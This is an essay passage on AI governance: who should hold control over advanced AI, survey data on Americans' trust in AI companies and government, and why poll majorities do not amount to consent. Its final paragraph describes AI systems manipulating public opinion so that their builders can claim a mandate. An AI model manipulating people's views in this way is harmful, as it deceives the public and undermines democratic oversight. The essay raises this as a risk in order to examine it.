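The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that "no single human, no single corporation and no single government" should be able to abuse AGI's power at the expense of the common good. He wants to prevent companies from capturing their governments, governments from oppressing their people, and countries from dominating one another. He thinks the political institutions needed for this do not yet exist, and that laws and treaties take years or even decades to set up.

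The surest way to meet this condition would be to let nobody hold the power alone. The condition rules out unchecked control by a benevolent founder or an elected government, but it leaves open who should decide. A parliament could set the aims, courts could enforce limits, and several companies could do the work. An international body could divide power in a similar way.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also avoid choosing a single authority. They ask how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their politics. They want everyone to benefit, decision-makers to be wise, technically competent and able to act quickly, and wealth and power to be no more concentrated than necessary. These aims conflict because consulting everyone takes time, but a small group of experts who could act quickly would hold more power.

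A superintelligent system might weaken some of the usual reasons for political participation. Voting provides information and makes officials consider different people's interests, but such a system might learn what people want without asking them. People might still value taking part for its own sake. Asking them would also give them a way to correct the system's builders if the builders wrongly claimed to know what everyone wanted.

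### Whom Americans trust to control AI

Recent surveys show little American support for leaving AI to its builders. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults published on 30 September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Respondents were also more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%).

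The US public does not have much confidence in the government either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party was better at dealing with it.

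For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Partnerships, either between several countries or between government and business, received more than half of the remaining choices. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues interpret "None of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

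For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". The firm ran the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. About half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Respondents who knew least about what current AI can do put technology companies first.

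The answer options in a poll can affect which answer ranks first. In a Fox News poll of voters, the technology industry was the most popular choice to oversee AI, with 28%. But the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61%: the states (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

### Why a majority in a poll is not enough

Sargent and colleagues argue that public trust matters because people may resist rules from an institution they distrust. That is a good reason for politicians to read polls, but trusting an institution is different from authorising it to act. A patient may trust one surgeon more than any other without having agreed to an operation. Choosing an institution in a poll doesn't set any limits on it or give people the power to remove its leaders later.

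These polls also asked only Americans, who cannot authorise anyone to rule the rest of the world. A worldwide poll would include everyone, but a majority could still choose something it has no right to impose. If 60% of people wanted to let a ruler use AI to silence the other 40%, their vote would not answer the minority's objections. Most people in the 24-country survey that Forethought cites approved of rule by a strong leader or the military.

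AI could also influence the opinions that pollsters measure. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) repeated his warning that AI could manipulate people's views. Builders with such a system could persuade the public to support them and then cite that support as the basis for their right to rule. They could corrupt a vote in the same way, so people would need independent information about what the AI was doing before their approval could count as authorisation.
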